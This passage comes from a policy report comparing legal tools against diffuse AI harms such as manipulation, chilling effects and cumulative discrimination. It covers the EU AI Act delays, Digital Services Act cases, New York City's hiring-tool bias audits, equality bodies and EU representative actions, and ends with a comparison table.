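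The amendments adopted in 2026 delayed the rules that would help most with discrimination. Duties for high-risk systems such as hiring and credit tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties will now apply from 2 August 2028. Tools already on the market when the duties begin will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities have until 2030 to make their systems comply. From 2 December 2026, the amendments also ban systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, a harm that usually has an identifiable victim.

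One of the delayed duties is the fundamental rights impact assessment. Before using certain high-risk systems, an organisation must describe whom the system will affect, what harm it might do to them, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. It must notify the authority of the results. This could reveal a problem before anyone loses a job or a benefit. But the duty applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders, and life and health insurers. An ordinary private employer can use the hiring tool without an assessment. Smuha's environmental model would also include public comment beforehand, which the Act does not require.

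Providers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a provider that discovered unlawful discrimination would have to report it even if nobody had been physically hurt. The normal deadline is 15 days, but it drops to two days if the breach is widespread and affects people in several countries. The authority that receives the report must then inform the bodies responsible for protecting rights.

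An authority that receives such reports from many companies could notice a pattern that no applicant could see. But a vendor cannot report the two-point deduction if nobody there knows about it, and a vendor that fears a fine has a reason not to look too closely. Reporting therefore works better when companies also have a duty to test.

Enforcement has barely begun. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that supervise the Act, and no authority appears to have fined a company for manipulation. The lack of fines doesn't show that companies are complying, because a ban that no one actively enforces produces no cases even when companies break it.

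### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is a better guide to what public supervision can achieve, because the Commission has been enforcing it against the largest platforms since 2023. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including harm to fundamental rights, elections and civic debate. They must also reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. Few other laws require a company to deal with harms that may have no individual victim.

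The Commission can act quickly when a new feature looks dangerous. In April 2024 it opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users with vouchers and other prizes for watching videos. TikTok had introduced the rewards in France and Spain without first assessing their addictive effects. By August TikTok had made a binding promise to withdraw them from the EU. The case took 105 days, while New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta took more than two and a half years to reach a judgment, which Meta appealed.

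The Commission takes longer to act on established features. In February 2026, two years after opening its investigation, it announced its preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations broke the Act because they were addictive. These are largely the features Biedscheid declined to interfere with in Meta's case. Preliminary findings do not bind the company, but the Commission doesn't have to show that any particular child became ill, and it can apply the same standard to TikTok's large competitors.

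Since October 2025 approved researchers have been able to request data that the platforms do not publish. This helps because victims of diffuse harms rarely know they have been harmed. A researcher could compare what a platform recommended to different groups, or find out who saw an advert before an election. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Act, from entering the country. Such pressure could make the Commission more cautious about enforcing the Act against American companies.

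One weakness is that the companies write their own risk assessments. Civil society groups complained that the first set, published in late 2024, contained little data and too little about risks from the platforms' own design. The Act also covers only some AI systems. It does not cover hiring tools, and a chatbot has the full duties only if it counts as a very large platform or search engine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over the size threshold. A companion app below the threshold would avoid those duties, no matter how manipulative it was.

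### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires the kind of outside test of hiring tools that the older applicants need. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias in the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants in advance that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how often it scores them above the median, and compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate.

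Few employers seem to comply. Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer that asks a recruiter to confirm every score can argue that the law does not apply.

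City officials have not made up for this. New York State's comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Relying on complaints was likely to fail because applicants who have never heard of the tool cannot complain about the missing audit.

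Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. A result that fails the four-fifths rule is useful evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, while the fine for a first violation of the audit law is at most $500. Later violations cost up to $1,500 each, and each day counts as a separate violation, so the total could be large if the city enforced the law seriously.

Even perfect compliance would not help the older applicants, because the audit does not cover age. It also does not require the employer to stop using a biased tool. The city could fix both problems with simple amendments. Catching disadvantages that add up across employers would be harder, because each audit covers one tool and nobody combines the results.

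### Equality bodies and group claims

Every EU country has at least one equality body, a public institution that promotes equal treatment and helps victims of discrimination. Two EU directives adopted in 2024 require countries to give these bodies enough resources, the power to investigate, and at least one way to act in court. Countries had until June 2026 to put the rules into national law. They can choose whether their equality body may sue in its own name or only on behalf of victims or in support of them. A body that needs a named victim may have to wait for someone to discover that an AI system has discriminated.

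A Dutch case shows that an oversight body can find discrimination without identifying an individual victim. The campaign group Global Witness placed job adverts on Facebook without targeting a particular audience, and Meta's algorithm showed an advert for a receptionist almost entirely to women. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated on the basis of sex. Nobody had to find a man who would have applied if he had seen the advert. However, the institute's rulings are not binding, and it cannot award damages.

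Once the delayed parts of the AI Act apply, equality bodies will also be able to obtain documents about high-risk systems and, if these are not enough, ask for a technical test, which could supply the two missing points directly. The main doubt is whether equality bodies will have enough staff and expertise to use these powers often.

The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, lets approved consumer organisations sue companies that break certain EU laws and harm consumers' collective interests. These laws include the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and, since August 2026, the AI Act. An organisation that asks only for an order to stop the practice doesn't have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the company was careless. It could therefore ask a court to ban the fake countdown clocks without finding a customer who was misled by them.

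Compensation is harder to obtain. The directive creates no new right to damages, so the organisation needs one from another law. The Dutch foundation SOMI sued TikTok and X in Germany in February 2025, partly under the AI Act, and is asking for hundreds of euros or more for each user. If it succeeds, the total could deter companies much larger than those a €100 award deters. But a court would first have to accept that the users suffered damage, the same obstacle individuals face.

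The directive protects people only as consumers. The older applicants can't use it to challenge the hiring tool, and it doesn't cover the employees who have stopped discussing a union. Voters can't use it either if their only complaint is that a chatbot has made an election less fair.

### How the mechanisms compare

The table shows how each mechanism applies to three diffuse harms and to harms with no legally recognized victim, such as a distorted election or an unreliable safety test.

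| Mechanism | Manipulation | Chilling effects | Cumulative discrimination | No victim in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State lawsuits | Good against false promises; untested against subtle influence | Weak, especially if the government is watching | Useful against one company at a time | Possible, but free speech limits the remedy |
| FTC action | Good for sales tricks | Weak | Limited under current priorities | Can investigate companies' claims about safety, but not most politics |
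| AI Act bans | Covers significant harm; no known fines | Covers emotion recognition at work, but not from text | Little effect | Uncertain, because significant harm must be likely |
| AI Act assessments and incident reports | Covers few systems | Some public-sector uses, mostly from December 2027 | Promising, but most private employers need no assessment | Some warning to authorities, if companies notice the problem |
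| Digital Services Act | Good on the largest platforms, but slow for established features | Covers risks to free expression on those platforms | Can expose biased advertising; does not cover hiring tools | The best fit, especially for elections |
| Local Law 144 audits | None | None | Covers sex, race and ethnicity, with poor compliance | None |
| Equality bodies | None, unless it discriminates | Little effect | Strong powers in some countries, but limited resources | Can sometimes act without an identified victim |
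| EU representative actions | Good for stopping consumer tricks; compensation is uncertain | Consumers only | Little use for job applicants | Little use outside consumer law |
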